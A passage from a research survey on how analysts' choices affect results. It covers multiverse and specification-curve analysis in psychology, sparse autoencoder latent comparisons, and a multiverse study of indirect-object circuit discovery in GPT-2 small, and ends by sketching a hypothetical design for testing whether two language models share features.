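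A rule that predicts a pair will pass when this layer error is at most 0.25 was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based only on the latents' directions was wrong for 57 to 86, and its best cutoff was a decoder cosine of 0.96, far above the usual 0.7. Li also made copies of SAEs that kept every decoder direction but reassigned the encoder rows, so that each pair had a decoder cosine of 1 but different activity. None of the 640 pairs passed, so a rule based only on directions would be wrong for all of them.

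Splitting explains few of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each latent's effect with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. This raised the number of passing pairs from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2, from 1,057 to 1,104 for SigLIP, and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the smaller dictionary. If the other SAE had split the same features among several latents, many more pairs should have passed. Li tested image encoders, with SAEs trained on 4,000 images, so splitting could still explain more of the failures in language models.

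## Multiverse and specification-curve analysis in psychology

Most of the studies above changed one analytic choice at a time. Psychologists and researchers in related fields have also studied what happens when all the choices vary together, either by giving the same data to many independent analysts or by having one team run every combination of defensible choices.

### Many teams, one dataset

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records of football players and referees and asked them whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias against dark-skinned players and nine did not.

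Some of this spread arose because the teams were not all answering the same question. According to Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the project in 2021 and greatly reduced the spread by keeping only analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity. For example, comparing all players and comparing only players in the same position are both sensible, but they need not give the same number.

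In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) sent 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people who had decided whether to accept gambles. Each team answered yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams used the same workflow. The share of teams answering yes was 84% for one hypothesis, 6% for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five. Teams could disagree even when their intermediate maps of brain activity were highly correlated, so some of the disagreement came from the later steps that turn a map into a yes or no answer.

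Organisers may have picked these datasets because they expected disagreement. To find out how typical such disagreement is, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) took a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. At least five analysts tested one claim from each study using the original data, and each reported the single result they thought best. In total, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses.

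Of these, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The sizes of the effects agreed less well. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 of the original in Cohen's *d*, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. How many of the 100 studies count as robust depends heavily on the standard:

| Standard for a robust study | Studies that meet it |
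|---|---|
| Every new estimate within 0.05 of the original | 5% |
| Every new estimate within 0.20 | 23% |
| Every analyst reaches the original conclusion | 34% |
| More than 80% of analysts reach it | 39% |
| More than half of analysts reach it | 80% |

If each reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree for about 22% of claims. The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that some claims are robust to almost any analysis, while others are fragile. Nearly half of the experimental conclusions held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. Neither the analysts' self-rated expertise nor the sample size made a visible difference.

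The new effects were also smaller on average (0.49 against 0.73), which could mean that the original researchers favoured large effects, that the new analysts favoured small ones, or both. The true disagreement could be larger than these figures, because the analysts had read the original paper and five people cannot try every reasonable analysis. Aczel and colleagues had also excluded studies whose results they could not reproduce with the original method. But some of the disagreement may come from poor reanalyses.

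### Running every combination

A single team can run a multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method using two studies by Durante and colleagues on whether fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes. Durante and colleagues had reported that single women were less religious and less socially conservative when fertile, while women in relationships showed the opposite pattern.

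Steegen et al. began by listing the choices needed to turn the questionnaires into a dataset. They took the alternatives from other papers by the same research group where possible, so these alternatives are hard to dismiss as unreasonable.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Which days of the cycle count as high and low fertility | 5 |
| How to estimate the start of the next period | 3 (2 in Study 1) |
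| Who counts as single | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women with irregular cycles, and by which measure of cycle length | 3 |
| Whether to exclude women unsure of their dates | 2 |

They then combined the options in every possible way, which gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations for Study 2. Some of these are inconsistent, for instance because they use a woman's reported cycle length for one step and her calculated length for another. Excluding inconsistent combinations leaves 210 for Study 2 and 120 for the smaller Study 1. Finally, they ran the original statistical test on every dataset and published all the p-values.

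| Outcome | Original p-value | Datasets with p < .05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, Study 1 | .012 | 6% |
| Religiosity, Study 2 | .004 | 42% |
| Social attitudes | .001 | 49% |
| Voting preference | .004 | 46% |
| Donation preference | .002 | 57% |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% |

A grid of the p-values for each combination shows why the results vary. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which might mean they were single or in a relationship. For social attitudes, the effect was almost always significant when these women were counted as single, and never when they were counted as in a relationship. More statistical analysis cannot settle which classification is right, but a clearer survey question could, and it would also have reduced the two multiverses to 40 and 70 datasets. Steegen et al. call this reduction deflating the multiverse,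 and recommend doing it through better measurement and more precise theory.

Steegen et al. (2016) deliberately set no threshold for calling a result robust, but they suggested averaging the p-values, which gives the expected p-value of a study that chooses among the options at random. They varied only how the data were prepared and kept the statistical model fixed.

### Drawing and testing a specification curve

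Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom", extended the idea to all analytic decisions and added a test of the results as a whole. A specification is one complete set of choices. The method, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, set out in a working paper and published in 2020, has three steps:

1. List all specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and do not duplicate one another. Taking the logarithm of $x + 1$ and of $x + 1.1$ are both valid, for example, but only one belongs in the set.
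2. Run them all, or a random sample if there are too many. Plot the estimates from lowest to highest and mark below each one the choices that produced it.
3. Remove the effect from the data by shuffling, run every specification again, and repeat this many times. Then compare the real curve with the shuffled ones.

In an invented example, six students take a memory test, drink either coffee or water, and then take two more tests.

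| Student | Drink | Before | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coffee | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| B | Coffee | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| C | Coffee | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| D | Water | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| E | Water | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| F | Water | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The researcher can use either test, can compare final scores or improvements over the first score, and can keep or exclude student F, who slept badly. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 specifications. The effect is the coffee group's average minus the water group's. With test 1, final scores and everyone included, it is 12.33 − 7.33 = 5. In order, the eight estimates are:

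| Effect of coffee | Test | Score | Student F |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.00 | 2 | Improvement | Excluded |
| −0.33 | 2 | Improvement | Kept |
| 0.67 | 2 | Final | Excluded |
| 1.17 | 1 | Improvement | Excluded |
| 2.33 | 1 | Improvement | Kept |
| 2.33 | 2 | Final | Kept |
| 2.83 | 1 | Final | Excluded |
| 5.00 | 1 | Final | Kept |

Coffee does better in six of the eight specifications, with a median effect of 1.75. Both negative estimates use test 2 with improvement scores, and excluding F always lowers the estimate.

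To find out whether that is surprising, the researcher reassigns the "coffee" and "water" labels. With six students, there are only 20 ways to label three of them "coffee", so the researcher can try them all. Each student keeps the same scores, and the reason for excluding F stays with F. In 12 of the 20 labellings, at least six specifications have the same sign, which gives a p-value of 0.6. In 6 of the 20, the median is at least 1.75 in either direction, which gives a p-value of 0.3. Simonsohn and colleagues count exact ties as half, which would lower these figures to 0.35 and 0.25. Either way, the data give little reason to think coffee helped.

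The eight specifications agree so often by chance because they all use the same six people. If the labels happen to put good performers in one group, most specifications will favour that group. Treating agreeing specifications as independent studies would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

### Hurricanes and job applications

Simonsohn and colleagues applied the method to a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people because the public takes them less seriously. They varied which storms to exclude, how to measure femininity, which control variables to include, the regression model, and whether the effect of a name should depend on the storm's severity. This gave 1,728 specifications, with estimates from 1 fewer death to 12 more. They also examined an experiment that sent employers fictitious CVs with randomly assigned names. For each claim they compared three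 summaries of the curve with those from 500 shuffled datasets:

| Claim | Median effect | Share with the predicted sign | Share that are also significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine-named hurricanes kill more | 1.63 deaths (p = .459) | 1,704 of 1,728 (p = .156) | 37 of 1,728 (p = .850) |
| Distinctively Black names get fewer callbacks | 3.1 percentage points (p < .002) | 90 of 90 (p = .125) | 85 of 90 (p < .002) |
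| Distinctively Black names benefit less from a better CV | 2.0 percentage points (p = .030) | 79 of 90 (p = .13) | 13 of 90 (p = .162) |

Almost 99% of the hurricane specifications have the predicted sign, but a share that high would occur fairly often even if names and deaths were unrelated. Agreement in sign is a weak test even for the well-supported finding about callbacks, where all 90 specifications agree. The claim about better CVs passes one of the three tests and fails the other two, so the choice of which test to use is a researcher degree of freedom.

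The shuffled comparison can remain valid even when individual specifications are badly calibrated, because the same flaws affect the shuffled curves. A related version for data without random assignment uses resampling instead. In the supplement to Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), *Specification curve analysis*, simulated regressions with a violated assumption detected a non-existent effect over 40% of the time, but the joint test did so only about 5% of the time. The joint test cannot correct a poor selection of specifications, and that selection is not always easy to reconstruct. For example, the hurricane options listed in the same supplement multiply to only 864 specifications, half the reported number.

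Critics of the hurricane study had published four letters, each arguing for a different analysis. The curve made some of that argument unnecessary, because even with the original selection of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice made the effect non-significant. Simonsohn and colleagues intend the method to separate disputes about which analyses are valid from differences that arise only because each side reported a few of the analyses it considered valid. They do not expect it to end the disputes about validity.

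### When pooling hides a real effect

A multiverse makes sense only if its options are interchangeable, and researchers rarely show that they are. This is the main objection of Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*. They describe three common ways in which options can fail to be equivalent:

- One measures the concept better than another.
- They estimate different effects.
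- One gives a less precise estimate, for instance because it excludes more people.

If a study has five choices with two options each, and one option is always better, only one of the 32 specifications makes the better choice every time. With three options each, it is one in 243. The median result then mostly reflects analyses that nobody should have run. A large set of specifications can also look exhaustive and impartial, even though someone chose every option in it. One multiverse on teenagers' well-being and digital technology included over 15,000 shortened versions of questionnaires. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimate that one of the full questionnaires had a reliability of about 0.80, while a single item from it had a reliability of only 0.14. Unreliable measures tend to make effects look smaller.

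They demonstrated the problem by simulating 300 people in whom inflammation directly increased depression, with a standardised effect of 0.20. Four blood markers measured inflammation, one of them badly. A multiverse analysis mechanically combined 19 ways of using the markers, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, giving 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, and only 27% of the estimates were significant. Someone who relied on that summary would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

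Most of the bias came from adjusting for fatigue, which both inflammation and depression cause in this simulation. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation are more likely to be depressed, since something else must explain their tiredness. Adjusting for fatigue therefore creates a negative association that offsets the real positive one.

Del Giudice and Gangestad propose sorting every choice into one of three types before building the grid:

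| Type | What the researcher knows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| E, equivalent | The options estimate the same effect about equally well | Cross them in one multiverse |
| N, non-equivalent | Some options are better, or they estimate different effects | Use the better ones, and analyse any others separately |
| U, uncertain | The options may differ, but nobody knows which is better | Run a separate exploratory multiverse for each and compare them |

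In the simulation, they treated two combinations of markers as equivalent, and likewise three outlier rules, which gave six specifications. They treated the role of fatigue as uncertain, so they ran each specification with and without adjusting for it. All six effects were significant and between 0.14 and 0.16 without the adjustment, but they fell to between −0.04 and 0.01 with it.

This is much more informative than a median of 0.01, but it does not show which answer is correct. The two assumptions about fatigue fit the data equally well, so a real researcher would need other evidence to choose between them. As Del Giudice and Gangestad acknowledge, the original 1,216-specification curve also showed that fatigue affected the direction of the results. A reader could have noticed this from the choices below the curve. The example is therefore a stronger case against summarising a mixed grid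 with one number than against running such a grid.

### Replies and remaining disputes

Rohrer and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of multiverse analysis, accept that the three types make sense in theory but expect them to be hard to apply. Social scientists are often unsure what causes what, so many choices will be hard to classify, and running a separate multiverse for each possibility makes more work for everyone. Without a preset plan, a researcher could also decide which options are equivalent after seeing which ones support the desired result. Del Giudice and Gangestad had already answered a similar worry by requiring researchers to justify each classification with evidence or theory, which at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

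Which analyses belong in the grid also depends on its purpose. A grid meant to criticise a published study, as in the fertility example, can include every analysis the researchers might plausibly have run, even if some answer different questions, because the freedom to switch questions is part of the problem. If the aim is to estimate an effect, all the specifications must target the same quantity. The hurricane grid would be open to objection if used this way, because it combines an overall effect of a name with effects that depend on the storm's severity.

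Two multiverse analyses of the same data can disagree. Orben and Przybylski concluded from one that the association between digital technology and teenagers' well-being is small. Twenge and colleagues rejected some of their analytic choices, built their own specification curve, and found a substantial negative association between social media and girls' well-being. The two analyses address different questions, and neither analysis can establish which question matters. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) proposes collecting the analytic options from many researchers, which would make it harder for one team to add or omit options selectively but would not by itself ensure that the options are equivalent.

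Rohrer and colleagues also warn against treating the share of specifications that favour a result as the probability that it is true. Adding ten near-copies of one analysis changes that share without adding evidence. They prefer to use a multiverse mainly as a reminder that an analysis could have been different, and not to take it too seriously as a method of inference. This seems too cautious where researchers can defend every option as a measure of the same thing, but the caution fits most of the large grids described here.

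### An early transfer to machine learning

Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, brought the method to machine learning. A psychologist can rerun a regression in a moment, but here each specification may require training a network, and settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) can take any value in a range. They therefore sampled the grid:

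1. Train networks at settings spread across the whole range.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result at untried settings and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Train more networks at the settings expected to reduce the total uncertainty most.
4. Repeat until the question has a clear answer or the budget runs out.

Ordinary tuning concentrates on the best settings, whereas this procedure tries to map all of them.

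Their first case study concerned Adam, a popular training method that adapts the step size for each weight. Some researchers had reported that a simpler method, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, was more accurate on new data. Others had replied that this advantage disappeared after tuning $\epsilon$, a small constant in Adam's formula that most people ignore. Bell and colleagues varied $\epsilon$ and the learning rate for one image classifier on one dataset. The simpler method did better over a wide range of learning rates, but Adam did better below about 0.001 and possibly at very high rates. The learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the difference between the methods, and $\epsilon$ almost none. Each side could therefore find settings that supported it, but these depended mainly on the learning rate rather than on $\epsilon$, which the dispute had focused on.

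The second case study asked whether networks generalise worse when they process more examples per training step. Bell and colleagues varied this number, the batch size, and the learning rate across three network designs and three image datasets. On two of the datasets, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, and they found no consistent disadvantage to large batches. On the third dataset, no network learned to classify new images.

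The evidence here is weaker than in the first case. The analysis excluded 124 of 224 training runs because they failed or did not fit the training data well enough. The test for whether batch size and learning rate interact favoured an interaction by a factor of only 1.7, or 2.9 without the third dataset. The accuracy maps are more persuasive than that test.

Bell and colleagues trained only one network at each setting and assumed that random variation was equally large across settings, which helped keep the project to 1,138 GPU hours and about $775. That assumption would be risky for SAEs, because the effect of the seed can depend heavily on settings such as dictionary width.

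## A multiverse analysis of circuit discovery in GPT-2 small

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, published in August 2026, Mahale applied multiverse analysis to the search for circuits, measuring how much the search depends on the analyst's choices. The study covers a single model, so it doesn't test universality, but anyone who claims that two models share a circuit first has to find one in each. Mahale was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same statement.

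### Finding a circuit for the indirect object task

The behaviour in question is indirect object identification (IOI). A model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers often measure success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" as the next token minus its score for "John". An automated search for the circuit takes five steps:

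1. Write the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects two nodes if the later one reads the earlier one's output. Mahale's graph of GPT-2 small has 156 components and 32,491 edges.
2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version that lacks the necessary information, for example one with three different names, so that no name is the right answer.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace what one edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 2.5, the edge has an effect of 1.5.
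4. Keep the edges with the largest effects. These form the circuit.
5. Ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with uninformative values, and check how much of the behaviour remains. This is the circuit's faithfulness.

Measuring every edge's effect exactly takes two passes through the model per edge, or about 65,000 passes for each prompt. Many researchers therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects from the gradient of the output. Another popular method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes those whose effect is below a threshold.

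### Earlier signs of fragility

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) reported that the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with other defensible ablations. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the score, and in one version the median was well above 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered it, and some combinations gave scores below 0%.

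Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the percentage a circuit recovers. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

Some of these options also change what the circuit has to do. If an analyst replaces activations outside the circuit with zeros, the model loses the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that work that out. Replacing them with averages over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. Miller and colleagues concluded that one cannot define the best circuit for a task without also specifying the ablation.

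A behaviour may also have several valid circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe an exhaustive search of tiny networks trained on logical functions. The search found multiple error-free circuits, multiple interpretations of each circuit, and more of both as the networks grew. For large language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits that barely overlap yet each perform the same task faithfully.

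Changing the sample of prompts can change the circuit too. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 resampled sets of prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average was 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means they share about 72% of their edges. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average exceeds 0.8. Better scoring of edges may help, since a newer method in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gave circuits at least as stable under resampling as those from a refined form of attribution patching.

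### The grid and the claim rule

Most of these studies varied one or two choices at a time, whereas Mahale crossed seven:

- the evaluation metric, which scores how well a circuit reproduces the behaviour
- the ablation operator, which sets the replacement values
- the discovery objective, which the search uses to rank edges
- the threshold, which determines how large the circuit is
- the type of corrupted prompt
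- the wording of the prompts
- the seed.

Every option in the grid came from a published implementation. Mahale pre-registered the grid, publicly committing to it before running the analysis. One of the software library's seven discovery objectives failed to run on the library's own standard task, and excluding it left 15,840 specifications.

Two circuits with different edges might still support the same conclusion, so Mahale compared conclusions as well as edges. Fixed, published code turned each circuit into a standard statement, with no human or language model involved. The main version, written for people who oversee the system, has nine possible statements, which depend on the circuit's size and which band of layers dominates it. A coarser version names only the band of layers, and the coarsest, written for people affected by the system's decisions, has only two possible statements.

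### Flip rate and modal share

Mahale summarised the results with two numbers. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different conclusions, and the modal share is the share of specifications that give the most common conclusion. If $n_c$ of $N$ specifications give conclusion $c$, then

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \text{modal share} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

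Suppose five of ten specifications place a behaviour in the late layers, three in the early layers and two in the middle. The modal share is 50%. The ten specifications form 45 pairs, of which 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%.

To find out how much standardising one choice would reduce disagreement, an analyst counts only the pairs of specifications that share that choice. Suppose five of the ten specifications used metric A, and four of these gave "late" and one gave "early". The other five used metric B, and one gave "late", two gave "early" and two gave "middle". Four of the ten pairs within A disagree, as do eight of the ten within B. With the metric fixed, the flip rate is therefore 12/20, or 60%.

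Flip rates also depend on how many conclusions are possible. If all conclusions were equally common, the flip rate would be about 67% with three possible conclusions and 89% with nine.

### How often the statements disagreed

Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a statement. The flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%. One of the two most common statements placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other placed it in the late layers, so two analysts could easily have told a regulator opposite things about the same model.

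Mahale proposed that a statement is fit to file only if at least 80% of defensible specifications support it. None of the six versions of the claim rule met this standard. The version with only two possible statements came closest, with 73% of specifications supporting the most common statement. The figure was 48% for the version that named only the band of layers.

Standardising any one choice would not have solved the problem:

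| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation operator | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The metric matters most, and fixing the seed barely changes the flip rate. A new seed could still change the statement, however. If every new seed reshuffled the statements at random, fixing the seed would leave the flip rate just as high, because the other six choices would still vary. Measuring the seed's effect requires comparing specifications that differ only in the seed.

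Fixing one choice at a time can miss the effects of combinations for the same reason. Mahale found that the interaction between the ablation operator and the type of corrupted prompt accounted for 78.8% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the metric accounted for 0.7%. Mahale infers that a standards body would do little to stabilise the statements by fixing the ablation operator. The table supports this if only the operator is fixed, but also fixing the type of corruption could have a larger effect.

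### The effect of circuit size

Much of the 73.2% flip rate comes from differences in circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and the main claim rule takes size into account, so small and large circuits often produce different statements. Among pairs of circuits of the same size, the flip rate is only 27.5%. Holding size fixed removes more disagreement than fixing any of the seven choices, although size results from those choices and the analyst doesn't choose it directly. When the statement also leaves out size and gives only the band of layers, the rate is 27.1%.

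These lower figures need the same scrutiny because the rate varies greatly with circuit size. The table compares Mahale's circuits with random edge sets of the same size.

| Edges in the circuit | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
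| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Almost 90% of the same-size pairs consist of two 10-edge circuits or two 10,000-edge circuits, so the average flip rate of 27.5% mostly combines 45% for the small circuits with 0% for the large ones. The 0% is not very reassuring, because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 components, and the rule can then produce only one statement. The largest discovered circuits probably agree for a similar reason. Among circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the same-size flip rate is about 45%.

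Controlling for circuit size also reversed the comparison with random circuits. With all sizes pooled, random circuits had a lower flip rate than discovered ones (67.7% against 73.2%), which would suggest that the search did worse than picking edges at random. With size held fixed, random circuits had the higher rate (42.3% against 27.5%). Mahale reports the reversal and treats the pooled comparison as an artefact. The size-controlled result is still an average, however, and discovered circuits disagree less than random ones only up to 200 edges. Between 500 and 2,000 edges they disagree more, because random circuits of that size touch nearly every part of the model and so have little room to differ.

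The overlap between circuits has the same problem. Mahale reports a median Jaccard index of 4% and describes the circuits as nearly disjoint. But a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit cannot have an index above 0.1%, even if the larger contains the smaller, and almost a fifth of all pairs are of this kind.

Missing specifications also distort the flip rate. Mahale discarded 52.3% of the specifications that ran because they produced no statement, and some metrics lost many more than others. Suppose two metrics start with 100 specifications each, and one always leads to "late" and the other always to "early". The flip rate is 50%. If 90 specifications survive for one metric and only 10 for the other, the rate falls to 18%, although the metrics still disagree completely. Uneven losses can also raise the rate, so the 73.2% could be too high or too low. Mahale set the rule for discarding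 specifications in advance and did not repair any that failed, which prevents selective rescue but does not correct for the uneven losses between metrics.

### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that different circuits may be partial views of one mechanism, which would make the differences between them less worrying. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, the model should predict D. In each model, they ran ACDC on three samples of prompts for each of four word-frequency ranges and for a mixture, which gave 75 circuits in total.

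Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but the differences hardly affected what the circuits could do:

- In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency range. Yet circuits were about as accurate on another sample's prompts as on their own, with average ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models.
- Edges found for only one frequency range improved accuracy on the other ranges nearly as much as on their own.
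- In all but the smallest model, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the circuits' accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They also trained small networks to follow two rules that did use different components. Their tests detected the difference, so the tests can find separate mechanisms.

Mahale's reply relies on whether circuits get the same examples right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples on average, but two unrelated circuits will also agree often if both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

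$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Mahale's circuits had a kappa of 0.015, which implies that chance would produce about 59.7% agreement. Kappa was below 0.05 at every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That is correct for individual examples, but it is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it seems. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% and rose with circuit size, and a third of Mahale's specifications produced circuits with just 10 edges. If an answer counts as correct when the circuit ranks the right name above the other one, 51% accuracy is close to chance. Two circuits at that level have a kappa near zero because neither performs the task. Circuits with 95% accuracy make few errors, and a difference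 in the ablation could determine which examples they get wrong.

The example-by-example evidence for a single mechanism is no stronger than the evidence against it. In the four larger Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. But these circuits had average accuracies of 88–96%, and circuits with those accuracies would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence for a single mechanism therefore comes from the other tests, such as the one showing that the shared edges recover almost all of the accuracy, and Mahale's kappa is compatible with those results.

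The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts but kept the search method, ablation and threshold fixed within each model. Their circuits for different frequency ranges still had average Jaccard indices of only 0.37 to 0.76. Changing the method can matter much more. When they used a refined form of attribution patching to find circuits of the same size, accuracy in the four larger models was 2–15%, compared with 88–96% with ACDC. Some of the disagreement in Mahale's grid may likewise come from methods that found poor circuits, rather than from several good circuits for one behaviour.

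If equally good circuits can concentrate in the early or the late layers, an analyst should not report either location as a fact about the model, even if the circuits share a mechanism. Reporting what the circuits have in common would be more defensible. *CIRCUS* does this for one analytic choice, the threshold, by keeping only the edges that appear at every threshold it tries. The resulting circuit is 28 times smaller than all the circuits combined but retains 86% of the full graph's causal influence.

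### One model, one task and one claim rule

Mahale's flip rate depends on a claim rule that one person wrote. The rate ranged from 39.5% to 76.8% across the six versions of the rule. Another author might have described circuits by the roles of their attention heads instead of by layers. That rule could be more stable if heads with the same role appear in different places, or less stable because it would have more possible statements.

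The grid also mixes options that Del Giudice and Gangestad would classify as non-equivalent, since ablating with zeros and ablating with averages define different tasks. Mixing them is appropriate for studying what analysts might report, but the 73.2% cannot be used to estimate how uncertain researchers should be about where GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object.

Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound because the software omits some defensible options, such as optimal ablation, a newer method. But adding options can also lower the rate. In the example with ten specifications, adding ten more that all give the result "late" would reduce the flip rate from 69% to 43%.

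Mahale's study measures how much defensible analyses of the same model differ, a baseline that claims of circuit universality usually lack. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) follows circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, it found that the algorithms stayed stable while the individual components changed. Such a comparison needs a same-model baseline, as comparisons of SAE latents do, but Mahale's figures cannot provide one for Pythia because they cover only GPT-2 small and the IOI task.

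Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, which performs the same task. The replication's grid has 924 combinations of settings and differs from the original only in using three seeds instead of five. Mahale set the criteria for success and failure before running any of it, and has promised to report the result, whatever it is, in a revision of the paper. The August paper contains no results from the replication.

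## Building a multiverse analysis for a universality claim

Mahale's grid needed no training because every specification searched the same finished model. A multiverse analysis of whether two models share features also has to vary the SAEs, and each SAE takes a training run. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) give a general procedure that suits this case: choose the result to test for robustness, list the choices behind it, keep the combinations that a researcher could defend, then run, plot and interpret them.

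This section uses a hypothetical example with invented results. A research group wants to test the claim that language models A and B learn mostly the same features. The models have the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The group trains SAEs with three architectures, two widths and five seeds on each model, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 60 dictionaries. It compares each of A's dictionaries only with B's dictionaries of the same architecture and width. That gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs for each of the six combinations of architecture and width, or 150 pairs in all. The group analyses each pair in 120 ways, which gives 18,000 specifications.

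Comparing every dictionary of A with every dictionary of B would give 900 pairs, but five in six would mix differences between the models with differences between SAE designs. Researchers who rely on public dictionaries often can't avoid this mixing. Lan and colleagues compared a Llama 3 SAE with 65,536 latents with a Llama 3.1 SAE that had 32,768 latents and a different architecture, because the library they used had only one SAE for Llama 3.

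### One quantity and one rule

The claim that two models learn "mostly the same features" has to be expressed as a number before anyone can vary the analysis. The raw fraction of shared features is a poor choice because it depends on how reproducible the SAEs are. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), 1.1% to 3.9% of latents had a unique match above a cosine similarity of 0.7 in a second SAE trained on the same model with a different seed. With SAEs like these, a shared fraction of 2% between two models would not be evidence that the models differ.

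The group therefore measures where the cross-model result falls between chance and the agreement of SAEs on a single model:

$$R = \frac{S_{AB} - S_0}{S_{\text{same}} - S_0}$$

Here $S_{AB}$ is the shared fraction between a dictionary of A and one of B, averaged over both directions of matching. $S_0$ is the same fraction when the two models read unrelated texts. $S_{\text{same}}$ is the average shared fraction between dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds. If $S_{AB}$ is 38%, $S_0$ is 2% and $S_{\text{same}}$ is 50%, then $R$ is 36/48 = 0.75. If $S_{\text{same}}$ is 86% instead, $R$ is 0.43.

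The reference requires no extra training. Five seeds form ten pairs, so the 60 dictionaries already contain 120 same-model pairs.

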